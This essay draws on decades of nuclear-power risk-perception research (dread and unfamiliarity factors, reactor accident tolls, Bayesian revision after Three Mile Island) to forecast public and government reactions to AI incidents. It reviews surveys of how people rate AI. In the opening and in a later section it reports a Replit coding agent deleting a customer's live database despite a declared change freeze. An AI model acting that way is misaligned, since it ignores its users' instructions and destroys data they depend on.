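# Predicting public reactions to AI incidents from risk perception research on nuclear power

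## How dread and unfamiliarity came to explain fear of nuclear power

Risk perception is people's own judgement of how dangerous an activity or technology is. Psychologists began to measure it in the 1970s and found that the public ranked dangers quite differently from how death counts would rank them. Much of the difference was associated with how much dread a hazard evokes and how unfamiliar it seems. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on both, and it has been the field's standard example ever since.

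The finding now interests people who want to know how the public and governments will respond to AI incidents. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or use causes harm or nearly does. In July 2025, for instance, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a declared freeze on changes. The customer got the data back, so this was closer to a near miss than a disaster. Whether a theory built around reactors can forecast reactions to such events depends first on what the theory claims, and it claims rather less than its popular version does.

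### From accident records to questionnaires

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr, then a dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, published an article in *Science* on how much risk a society accepts in return for a given benefit. Starr inferred this from accident records rather than by asking people. He assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, what Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, call an "essentially optimum" balance between an activity's risks and benefits. This method is called revealed preference. Starr concluded that acceptable risk grows with roughly the cube of the benefit. His more famous conclusion was that, for the same benefit, people will accept about 1,000 times more risk from things they choose to do, such as skiing, than from things others impose on them, such as food preservatives.

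The factor of 1,000 did not hold up when Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's data and could not reproduce the relationships he reported. The line for involuntary risks rested on four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to plot. Without that point, involuntary risk rose with the sixth power of benefit and voluntary risk with the power of 1.8, so the two lines crossed and no constant ratio separated them. The benefit figures were also uncertain. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person per year, but an equally reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control mattered to people. Their deeper objection was that people accept or refuse a risk according to how large they think it is, while death records show only how large it was.

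Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues therefore asked people directly. Their 1978 paper, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, founded the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for the few dimensions behind the ratings. The 76 raters were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and some of their husbands. They rated 30 items, including nuclear power, handguns, smoking, surgery, vaccinations, bicycles and food colouring.

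Some raters judged the risk of dying from each item and others judged its benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so that a 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial. Everyone then said how much safer each item would have to become to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be. Last came nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
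- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can avert it
- whether it is new or old
- whether it kills one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread "on the level of a gut reaction"
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Only the last two correlated clearly with perceived risk, at about 0.65 in absolute value. The correlation was 0.08 for voluntariness, the quality Starr had singled out, and 0.05 for newness. Acceptance of risk is a separate matter, and there Slovic and colleagues found Starr partly right. People do tolerate more risk from activities they think highly beneficial, but that tolerance depends on familiarity, control, catastrophic potential and fairness as well as voluntariness.

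### How nine ratings became two dimensions

Many of the nine ratings were correlated. People tended to rate hazards they considered voluntary as controllable and well known too. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying scores that reproduce most of the variation in such overlapping ratings. An invented example illustrates this with four hazards, each rated on four scales from 1 (low) to 7 (high).

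| Hazard | Kills many at once | Dreaded | New | Poorly understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Commercial flying | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Food colouring | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Bicycles | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two left-hand ratings have a correlation of 0.92, as do the two right-hand ratings, but there is almost no relation between the pairs. The ratings in each pair therefore measure nearly the same thing, and their average can replace them. Nuclear power then scores 6.5 on both averages, flying 6.5 and 1.5, food colouring 1.5 and 6.5, and bicycles 1.5 on both. These two scores, called factors, keep 96% of the variation in the original four ratings. The correlation between a rating and a factor is called the rating's loading, and here each rating has a loading of 0.98 on its own factor.

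Researchers choose the names "dread" and "unfamiliarity" themselves, after looking at which ratings load on each factor. The factors can only reflect qualities that people were asked to rate. In the 1990s, McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic had 68 students rate 65 threats to the natural environment on 30 scales and found five factors.

In the 1978 data, two factors explained 80% of the variation in the nine ratings, 59% for the first and 21% for the second. These factors differed somewhat from the ones in later textbooks. Lack of control, newness and poor knowledge all loaded on the first factor, while the gut-dread rating split almost evenly between the two. The second factor mostly reflected whether a mishap would kill. Later studies with more hazards and more scales produced the textbook factors, and Slovic's review in *Science*, *Perception of risk* (1987), presented them in the form most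 people now know, a map of 81 hazards with one factor on each axis. Dread on this map combines perceived catastrophe, fatality, lack of control and gut-level fear. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", combines seeming new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed, which is rarely mentioned.

### Where nuclear power fell

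In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked further groups to rate the risk of the same 30 items. League members and college students both ranked nuclear power the riskiest. Members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth, and fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it 20th, below bicycles and swimming. League members ranked X-rays only 22nd, although X-rays also expose people to radiation, while the experts ranked them seventh.

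The League members rated nuclear power the greatest risk on the list, even though they estimated that it caused only about 20 deaths in an average year, the fewest for any item. Lay raters did misjudge some death tolls, sometimes wildly. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a classroom handout that reprints some of the figures, lists a technical estimate of 150,000 American deaths a year from smoking, while the League members estimated 6,900 and the students 2,400. But overestimating annual deaths can't explain the League members' rating of nuclear power. The experts' risk ratings followed annual deaths so closely that they practically equated the two, while lay ratings followed deaths only moderately.

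The lay raters were thinking of disastrous years. When asked how much worse such a year would be than an average one, almost 40% gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than a quarter implied 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, the US government's main analysis at the time, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. The lay raters also placed nuclear power at or near the undesirable end of all nine scales. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by Slovic and colleagues, argued that nuclear power's origins in the atomic bomb might explain why people dreaded reactors but not diagnostic X-rays.

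Slovic and colleagues also declined to call the public irrational. Nobody could check the official odds against experience, and a review committee had already concluded that the Reactor Safety Study understated its own margins of error. But people also tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, and a vivid, much-discussed accident is easy to imagine. They thought that even a lecture meant to reassure an audience, by going through the improbable ways waste might leak, could leave it more frightened.

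### What the model claims

The central claim, according to Slovic and colleagues, is that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier lay people think it is, the more they want the risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they want. Unfamiliarity explains less of these attitudes. Researchers later used it mainly to explain why some small accidents cause great alarm because people read them as warnings (their signal value).

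*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of perceived risks had changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and nuclear power was still second only to handguns. Of the 30 items, it was also the most dreaded, the least controllable and the most likely to be fatal in a mishap. But on unfamiliarity it had fallen from a conspicuous outlier to tenth place. Across all the items, dread and unfamiliarity accounted for about 60% of the differences in perceived risk. More dread went with more perceived risk, but more unfamiliarity went with less. Handguns and smoking, for example, kill in ways everybody understands. The sample was small and the list of hazards dates from the 1970s, so the reversal may not hold for newer technologies. Even so, the evidence doesn't support adding the two scores together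 as if both increased fear.

The same people also rated how much they dreaded a thing and how risky it was in the same sitting, so a strong correlation between the two answers does not show that dread explains perceived risk. The points on the map are group averages, and other researchers found large differences between individuals in how much weight they gave each dimension. In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected that the whole approach ignores the social processes that determine what a society fears. The same year, Otway and Thomas argued that disputes over "risk" are often really about who gets to decide and who bears the harm. Slovic and colleagues conceded that there is no "universal cognitive map" and that the link from perceptions to behaviour remained to be worked out, but they expected the method to help forecast reactions to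 particular technologies, such as genetic engineering.

### The three accidents

The original ratings date from 1976. Organised opposition was already delaying American plants before any of the accidents people now associate with nuclear fear. The releases below are of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held. Nearly all of the release was xenon and krypton gas, and President Carter's commission of inquiry estimated that it included less than one terabecquerel of iodine-131. Nobody died at the time. A group of federal agencies projected about one extra cancer death among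 the two million people living within 50 miles. In 1997, the epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues reported that cancer rates had risen downwind, but other researchers dispute that interpretation.

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine ran a safety test on a reactor of unstable design. Power surged, explosions tore the reactor open, and it burned for about ten days with no containment building around it. About 1.8 million terabecquerels of iodine-131 escaped. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. Estimates of later cancer deaths depend on how many lightly exposed people the analyst includes. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the most exposed people. A year later the World Health Organization projected up to 9,000 across the contaminated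 parts of three countries. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) estimated 16,000 for Europe by 2065. Greenpeace estimated about 93,000.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted down, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings of reactors 1, 3 and 4. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the plant released 100,000 to 500,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131, and has found no harm to residents' health that it can attribute to radiation. Japan's government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to exposure. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson (2012) estimated that the radiation would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100. Fukushima prefecture has registered more than 2,300 deaths from the disruption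 that followed the disaster, many among elderly evacuees.

These death tolls do not clearly show that either the experts or the public were right. The 10,000 deaths feared by a League member fall within the range of projections for Chernobyl, but that reactor lacked the containment that American plants had. At Fukushima, the evacuation very probably killed more people than the radiation will.

### Why people compare AI with nuclear power

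OpenAI's leaders said in 2023 that the most advanced AI would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. In 2025 the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a conversation in which the head of a leading AI company called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, reasoning that nothing smaller would get governments to regulate AI.

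The comparison is appealing because, with AI as with reactors in the 1970s, specialists disagree about catastrophes that have not happened, and the accident record is too short to settle the matter. But the two remarks draw on different parts of nuclear history. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, before any of the three accidents, out of worry about weapons. Russell's anecdote includes a prediction that governments will regulate after a bad enough accident. By contrast, Fischhoff and colleagues had asked people how they felt about 30 hazards, most of which were not in the news at the time.

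## Deciding what to predict and what would count as overreaction

A prediction that the public will "react" to an AI incident is hard to get wrong, because people might read about the incident, worry about it, stop using the product or ask for a law, and they can do any one of these without the others. A testable forecast specifies the outcome, the people, the size of the change and the date. For example, one might predict that the share of American adults who want stricter rules for AI will be five percentage points higher a month after an incident than before it, and that half of the rise will remain a year later.

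### Six outcomes

| Outcome | How to measure it | How fast it typically moves | Did the psychometric model cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | News stories, web searches, the share of people who call the issue the country's biggest problem | Within hours, fading in weeks | No |
| Perceived risk | Ratings of how risky the technology is | Within days, often fading over months | Yes |
| Acceptance | Polls on allowing more of it, ratings of how much safer it should be | Weeks to years | Yes |
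| Use | Sales, bookings, active users, share of electricity | Days for an app, decades for power stations | No |
| Demand for regulation | Polls on stricter rules, petitions, letters to legislators | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Government action | Orders, laws, budgets, closures | Days for an emergency order, years for a law | No |

Nuclear power and AI differ most in how easily people can avoid using them. A household can't easily refuse the nuclear share of its electricity, so people who disliked reactors had to object through polls, protests and votes. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can stop using it the same day. Or they may keep using it but want stricter rules, as many drivers do with cars.

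Behaviour can change quickly and then change back. In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's collected papers, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) cites the finding that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline steadily as memories fade. Demand for regulation can reverse too. Parents in New York wanted asbestos taken out of their children's schools, although experts thought the risk was small. The parents turned against the work when they learned it required closing the schools for weeks, even though nothing about the asbestos had changed.

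Government action is the furthest from anything the psychologists measured, but public fear does seem to influence it. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency compared how the public and its own experts ranked health risks. The public's top five included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, neither of which the experts ranked at all. Indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, was near the bottom of the public's list but high on the experts'. The agency noted that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's concerns. The comparison shows which hazards get money, but not how much one accident adds to their funding.

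### Differences between hazards and changes in one hazard

One stated aim of *Perception of risk* was to provide a basis for "understanding and anticipating public responses to hazards". But Slovic's model explains why people fear some hazards more than others at one moment, while forecasting the reaction to an incident means predicting how fear of a single hazard will change.

Suppose that, across 30 hazards, each extra point of dread on a seven-point scale goes with 10 more points of perceived risk. A hazard that scores 6 on dread will probably seem about 30 points riskier than one that scores 3. To forecast an accident's effect, we would also need to know how much dread the accident adds, and whether the same 10 points apply when dread of a single hazard changes. A questionnaire given once can't show either, because it compares different hazards at one time and doesn't track how ratings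 of any one hazard change.

Nuclear power's dread ratings were already near the top of the scale in 1976, three years before Three Mile Island. They had little room to rise, so a forecast based on rising dread would have predicted little change. Nuclear power's rank barely changed between the 1976 ratings and the 2013 repeat, a period that includes Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but two surveys 37 years apart would miss any jump that faded in between.

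Raters also fill in questionnaires alone, whereas people talk to each other after an accident. Sunstein complained that Slovic had paid too little attention to this. Talking about a risk makes it more vivid, which leads to more talk. Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran called this loop an availability cascade. The psychometric ratings can still suggest which technologies people already fear before an accident, but predicting how far opinion or policy will move requires base rates, meaning how far it usually moved after comparable events.

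### Two benchmarks

An overreaction has to be judged against some standard. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines a policy overreaction as one that imposes "objective and/or perceived" social costs without benefits that offset them. This reflects how people use the word, but because perceived costs count, any policy with enough unhappy critics would qualify. Under a stricter definition, a response is an overreaction if it is larger than the harm done and the new information about future harm would justify, and an underreaction if it is smaller.

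The harm an incident has done is usually easier to establish than what it reveals about future harm. The harm done includes deaths, injuries, money lost and, after Fukushima, the damage from the evacuation itself. An incident can do little harm but reveal a lot about future harm, or the reverse. If a wing cracks in flight and the aircraft lands safely, nobody is hurt, but an airline would be sensible to ground every aircraft of that design. A fatal car crash on an ordinary road does far more harm, but people learn almost nothing from it about the next crash.

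Overreaction needs to be judged separately for each of the six outcomes, because the public could become more frightened than an accident warrants while the government does too little to prevent the next one.

### Whether lay fear is a mistake

To apply the benchmarks, someone has to decide how likely future harm is and how bad it would be. Sunstein thought that experts usually do this better than the public, and that the public is usually wrong when the two disagree. Slovic thought the public had a "rival rationality" that deserved respect.

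Sunstein's best argument is that the questionnaires may not show that qualities such as dread make people see a risk as large. The raters did not come up with the qualities themselves, and people who already thought pesticides deadly might then have rated them as dreaded and uncontrollable too. "Dread" may be little more than another word for thinking that a risk is large. People certainly make factual errors, overestimating deaths from tornadoes, homicide and botulism, which make the news, and underestimating deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. On a list of ninety hazards, pesticides ranked seventh and X-rays 30th, a gap that Sunstein doubted voluntariness or fairness could explain. Following the social scientist Howard Margolis, he suggested that people think of the benefits of X-rays but forget those of pesticides. If so, lay people care about lives much as experts do but get the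 numbers wrong, and a government that follows them will spend money on small dangers while people die from larger ones, such as radon.

Slovic argues that a death count leaves out relevant facts about a risk. Suppose a factory imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on its neighbours, and a mountain poses the same risk to climbers. The two risks look the same in a table of expected deaths, but the neighbours didn't choose theirs, may gain nothing from it and can't easily stop it. Ignoring those facts is itself a moral judgement, and engineers have no special authority to make it.

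The League members feared nuclear power most even though they thought it caused the fewest deaths in an average year, so they don't fit the simplest version of Sunstein's account. But their fear of a disastrous year was partly a belief about facts, and whether it was mistaken depends on how well anyone knew the odds of a disaster.

The argument resumed when Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) objected, in *Fear of Democracy*, that Sunstein had ignored how people's worldviews shape their fears. The Cultural Cognition Project's later retrospective, *Key Insight* (2016), explains that this mattered to them because disputes over nuclear power, gun control and the HPV vaccine divide the public itself, which errors shared by everybody can't explain. Sunstein (2006) replied, in *Misfearing*, that cultural influence is one way limited human reasoning goes wrong, and so is not an alternative to his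 account. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered, in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, that worldviews shape experts' judgements too, and that a democracy can't simply dismiss the public's. Neither side won, but a forecaster should take the point about division seriously, because an average that stays flat after an incident may hide two camps moving apart.

Sunstein accepted that some deaths deserve extra weight. People will pay more to avoid dying of cancer than of heart disease, for instance. He also noted that when the Environmental Protection Agency analysed limits on arsenic, it tried adding 7% to the value of the risk because people neither chose nor controlled their exposure.

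A premium like that helps separate values from facts. Suppose a regulator normally spends up to $10 million to prevent one death. After an accident, it adopts a rule that costs $50 million for each death officials expect it to prevent. Supporters could defend the rule by saying that these deaths are five times as bad as others, but a 7% premium is far too small to support that. Or they could say that the accident showed the danger to be five times greater than officials had believed. This second defence is a claim about evidence, and for Three Mile Island we can roughly check how much the accident could have raised estimates of the danger.

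### How much one meltdown should change an estimate

Officials began with little more than a poll of experts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the poll that the Atomic Energy Commission relied on in 1957 put the chance of a major accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

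The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how often a reactor core would melt. It was the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. Rasmussen's team started from possible failures, such as a broken cooling pipe, and traced what would follow if each safety system worked or didn't. They estimated each system's chance of failing from data on components, operator errors and maintenance. For example, if a pipe broke once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling then failed one time in 50, that path would melt a core once in 50,000 reactor-years. Adding up all the paths gave about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years for the 100 reactors that planners expected by about 1980.

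When the study appeared, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without any fuel melting. About 50 plants were operating, so the total was roughly 400 reactor-years by the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. If the study's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of a meltdown by then was 400 in 20,000, or 2%.

When an event given a 2% chance happens, it may be bad luck or a sign that the estimate was too low. How far to revise the estimate depends on how much evidence supported it. Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of revising beliefs as evidence arrives, offers a simple way to calculate the revision. It usually represents an unknown accident rate with a gamma distribution, which spreads belief over many possible rates. Using this distribution is like basing the original estimate on an imaginary record of accidents, and the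 distribution's shape parameter is the number of accidents in that record.

With a shape of 1, the study's estimate counts as much as observing one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. With a shape of 0.1, it counts as much as a tenth of a meltdown in 2,000 reactor-years, which is the same average rate with a tenth of the evidence. To update the estimate, we add the real meltdown and the 400 real reactor-years to these imaginary totals, then divide meltdowns by reactor-years.

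| Shape | Imaginary record | With Three Mile Island added | New estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 meltdowns in 200,000 years | 11 in 200,400 | 1 in 18,200 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 in 20,400 | 1 in 10,200 | 2.0 times |
| 0.1 | 0.1 in 2,000 | 1.1 in 2,400 | 1 in 2,200 | 9.2 times |

The exact number of reactor-years hardly matters. Using 450 instead of 400 changes the last increase from 9.2 to 9.0.

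A shape of 0.1 describes a reasonable belief that reactors are probably very safe but might not be. It puts half the probability on meltdown rates below about one in three million per reactor-year, and about 2% on rates worse than one in 2,000. A meltdown within 400 reactor-years would be extremely unlikely at the low rates and fairly unsurprising at the high ones. After the accident, the probability of a rate worse than one in 2,000 rises from about 2% to about a third.

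Rasmussen's team gave their probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five either way. If that is read as a 90% range, the shape parameter is about 1.4, and one meltdown would raise the estimate by about 70%. But reviewers had already said that the study's margins were too narrow, and anyone who agreed could defend a much larger revision. With the ninefold increase, 100 reactors would have a meltdown about every 22 years instead of every 200. The fivefold defence of the $50 million rule would be plausible under that increase, but would fail under the twofold one.

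Expected harm also depends on how much damage a core melt does, not just how often one happens. The study had put the most likely toll of a core melt at less than one death, and nobody died at the time of the accident. It had also assumed that a melted core would eventually get through the containment, but the containment at Three Mile Island held against a partial melt. So the accident was bad news about how often cores melt and mildly good news about the consequences. Someone who became more worried about meltdowns in April 1979 was responding sensibly to evidence, but the accident gave no reason to conclude that the next one would kill thousands.

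No American commercial reactor has melted down since the accident, but we can't tell from that which revision was right. The larger estimate may have been too high, or the changes to equipment and training that followed the accident may have worked.

### AI has no agreed accident rate

AI has no accepted equivalent of the one in 20,000 figure, or even of the 400 reactor-years. Incidents could be counted per conversation, per hour of an agent's work, per company or per model, so the same failure might be one in a billion conversations and one in fifty models. The record also goes out of date quickly, because AI developers replace their models within months. Rasmussen's team warned against applying their figure to 1,000 reactors in 2000, because later reactors would differ from those of 1975. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so one failure can be evidence about all of them, as with the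 cracked wing.

A sharp rise in concern after the first serious incident of its kind is therefore weak evidence of overreaction. If the earlier estimate was little more than a guess, someone reasoning well would revise it a lot. Later incidents of the same kind justify smaller revisions. In the example with a shape of 0.1, the first meltdown multiplies the estimate by nine, and a second one 400 reactor-years later would multiply it by another 1.6.

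A forecaster can deal with this by writing down a range of reasonable starting estimates before an incident happens, some held firmly and some loosely, and working out how strong a response each would justify. A response counts as an overreaction only if it exceeds what the most loosely held estimate would justify, and as an underreaction if it falls short of what the most firmly held one would justify. When responses fall between those limits, people are disagreeing about their starting estimates, and the incident can't show whose was right.

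The Replit agent deleted a customer's database despite a freeze. The customer got the data back, so the harm alone would justify little more than an apology and a refund. The incident gave a manager who had trusted the freeze good reason to think again, but it taught almost nothing to an engineer who already assumed that such agents sometimes ignore instructions. Keeping agents away from live databases is easy enough to make sense to both of them, while a legal ban on coding agents would impose a far greater burden than either could justify from that one event.

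## Placing AI on the scales of dread and unfamiliarity

How people see a technology before an incident affects how they interpret the news of it, so a forecast must account for how people already rate AI on dread and unfamiliarity. Researchers still use the 1978 method to measure this, but the result for AI depends heavily on what they ask, what they call "AI", what they compare it with and who answers.

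### How to take the measurement

The questions should cover every part of both dimensions, as in the table below. Its ratings are made up, and each represents a sample's average answer on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high).

| Made-up ratings | AI in general | Chatbot for health advice | AI running a power grid | Nuclear power | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could kill many at once | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
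| Harm likely to be fatal | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Hard to control | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Gut-level fear | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **Dread (average)** | **4.0** | **2.0** | **5.5** | **6.0** | **3.0** |
| New | 6 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to observe | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Delayed harm | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Poorly understood | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| **Unfamiliarity (average)** | **5.0** | **4.0** | **5.0** | **4.5** | **1.5** |

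"AI in general" scores 4.0 for dread, but one of the two uses scores much higher and the other much lower. A score of 4.0 would be too low a starting point for forecasting the reaction to an AI system blacking out a city, and too high for a chatbot giving someone bad advice about a rash. A questionnaire should therefore name particular uses, but also keep the general label, because headlines and bills often refer simply to "AI".

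Real answers vary about as much as the invented ones. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, each of about 1,300 American adults, in which people said what effect they expected AI to have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. For medical research, 57% expected a good effect and 16% a bad one. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a good effect and 69% a bad one.

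How much people worry about AI also depends on the kind of danger. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises three online experiments that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more afraid of such a catastrophe, but they still worried more about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. A questionnaire that introduces AI as a possible cause of extinction does not measure the same attitudes as one that introduces it as hiring software.

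A score also means little without others to compare it with. In the made-up table, AI in general falls between cars and nuclear power on dread, somewhat closer to cars. If the researchers had compared it only with phishing emails, at 2.0, and online shopping scams, at 2.5, AI would be the most dreaded item on the list, even though nobody had changed their mind about it. Anyone who wants to apply lessons from reactor accidents to AI needs nuclear power on the list, along with something familiar that kills many people, such as cars, and something new that kills few.

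The ratings also depend on who gives them. Suppose people who use AI regularly give it a 3 for dread and people who never use it give it a 5. A sample with equal numbers of each averages 4.0, but an online panel in which 80% are regular users averages 3.4. Many psychologists recruit through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its members are probably more at ease with computers than most people. The sample should come from the group whose reaction one wants to forecast, such as voters, parents or the staff of a regulator.

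### Where raters have put AI

The closest thing to a standard psychometric study of today's AI is an Italian study, *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025, 300 workers, about half of them in information technology, rated how risky seven digital hazards were. They then rated each hazard on nine qualities, five for dread and four for unfamiliarity. All the scales ran from 1 to 7.

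| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and card details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar hazard, scoring almost a point higher on unfamiliarity than the next. Its dread score was near the middle of the list and only slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Yet the workers rated only browsing as less risky. This suggests that being new and poorly understood is not enough to make a hazard seem risky.

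The study can't show how people see the AI systems most likely to cause a serious accident. Carbone and colleagues described generative AI to participants as software that produces text, images and video, and gave ChatGPT as an example. That description doesn't suggest an agent that can delete a database or break into a network. The dread questions also didn't cover whether the hazard could kill many people at once, which is the central concern with nuclear power. All seven hazards were digital, so the table can't show how AI compares with a reactor.

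*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, a much larger set of ratings that covers 1,004 sources of risk, including both artificial intelligence and nuclear energy. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were, and another group of 2,360 rated them on the nine qualities from the 1978 study. Dread and perceived risk were still linked, even though different people rated each. When the researchers tested their formula on items they hadn't used to fit it, the nine qualities accounted for 82% of the differences in average perceived risk.

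The two-dimensional map did less well. Hussain and colleagues found only one strong dimension behind the nine ratings. This dimension resembled dread and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second was barely more important than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and lack of knowledge should have defined the second dimension, but they were related at least as closely to the first. Unfamiliarity may therefore be a less distinct dimension across a thousand hazards than across 30 or 80.

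Adding information about which words people associate with each risk raised the share explained to 91%. So the nine questions leave out things that affect perceived risk, apparently including how common a word is and some of the emotions it carries.

The Basel ratings are public, which makes them a useful baseline for comparing AI with nuclear energy, but the researchers finished collecting them on October 10, 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT. They also used labels of only one or two words, so raters had to decide for themselves what "artificial intelligence" meant.

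Two surveys asked respondents about both AI and nuclear power in plainer terms. In the summer of 2017, the security company ESET had 740 American adults rate how much risk 15 hazards posed to health, safety or prosperity. ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity (2017), reported an average of 4.47 for nuclear power and 3.47 for AI. About 36% thought the risk from nuclear power was high or very high, compared with 17% for AI. Nuclear power ranked ninth and AI fourteenth, ahead of only medical X-rays. Criminals hacking into computer systems ranked first, with an average of 5.41. An AI system that breaks into computers fits both the highest-rated hazard and one of the lowest, so the rating for "AI" alone would have been a poor guide to how Americans might react to it.

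France's nuclear safety authority runs the other survey, a yearly barometer of French perceptions of risk. *Baromètre 2025 La perception des risques par les Français* (Lutun, 2025) is based on answers from 2,135 adults in November 2024. AI was new to the list of risks that year. According to the authority's own summary (ASNR, 2025), only 18% thought AI carried a high risk of death, compared with 78% for cancer and 17% for medical X-rays. When asked which installations were most likely to cause a serious accident in France, 24% named nuclear plants, more than named any other installation. For both AI and nuclear plants, 43% trusted the authorities to protect them.

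ESET's figures put AI well below nuclear power in perceived risk, but they are nine years old and neither survey measured dread or unfamiliarity. The 1978 questions also ask about death, which suits hazards that kill people, but Americans expect AI to do the most harm to privacy, children's safety online and jobs. A person can be very worried about all three and still truthfully answer that AI is unlikely to kill anyone. Researchers should probably ask about serious harm to many people at once as well as about deaths, and report the two separately so that the answers about deaths can still be compared with the nuclear ratings.

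### Why benefits matter

Ratings of dread don't capture why people tolerate a hazard. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 Germans about benefits as well as risks. They wrote 71 one-line scenarios for the next ten years, from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat, and gave each person 15 at random. People rated each scenario on how likely it was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. The technique, which *Mapping acceptance* (2024) describes, produces maps that look like Slovic's but lets researchers choose the axes in advance. Brauner and colleagues chose risk and benefit, so their results don't show where AI falls on dread or unfamiliarity.

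Benefit had a weight of 0.71 in people's overall view of a scenario, and risk had a weight of −0.50. Both weights are standardised, so they are measured in standard deviations. If people rate a scenario one standard deviation above average in both usefulness and risk, the usefulness adds 0.71 to its overall rating and the risk subtracts 0.50. They would like it slightly more than a typical scenario, by 0.21 standard deviations, even though they think it unusually dangerous.

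Together, risk and benefit accounted for 96% of the differences in overall value. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because rating something "useful" is nearly the same as rating it "positive."

In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), how likely people thought a scenario was had no significant relationship with how they valued it. But participants rated how good or bad the development would be *if it came true*, which they could do without considering the odds. I might think a burglary equally bad on a safe street or a dangerous one, but I would only buy a better lock on the dangerous one. So the finding doesn't rule out that an incident could change people's minds merely by showing that a feared event can happen.

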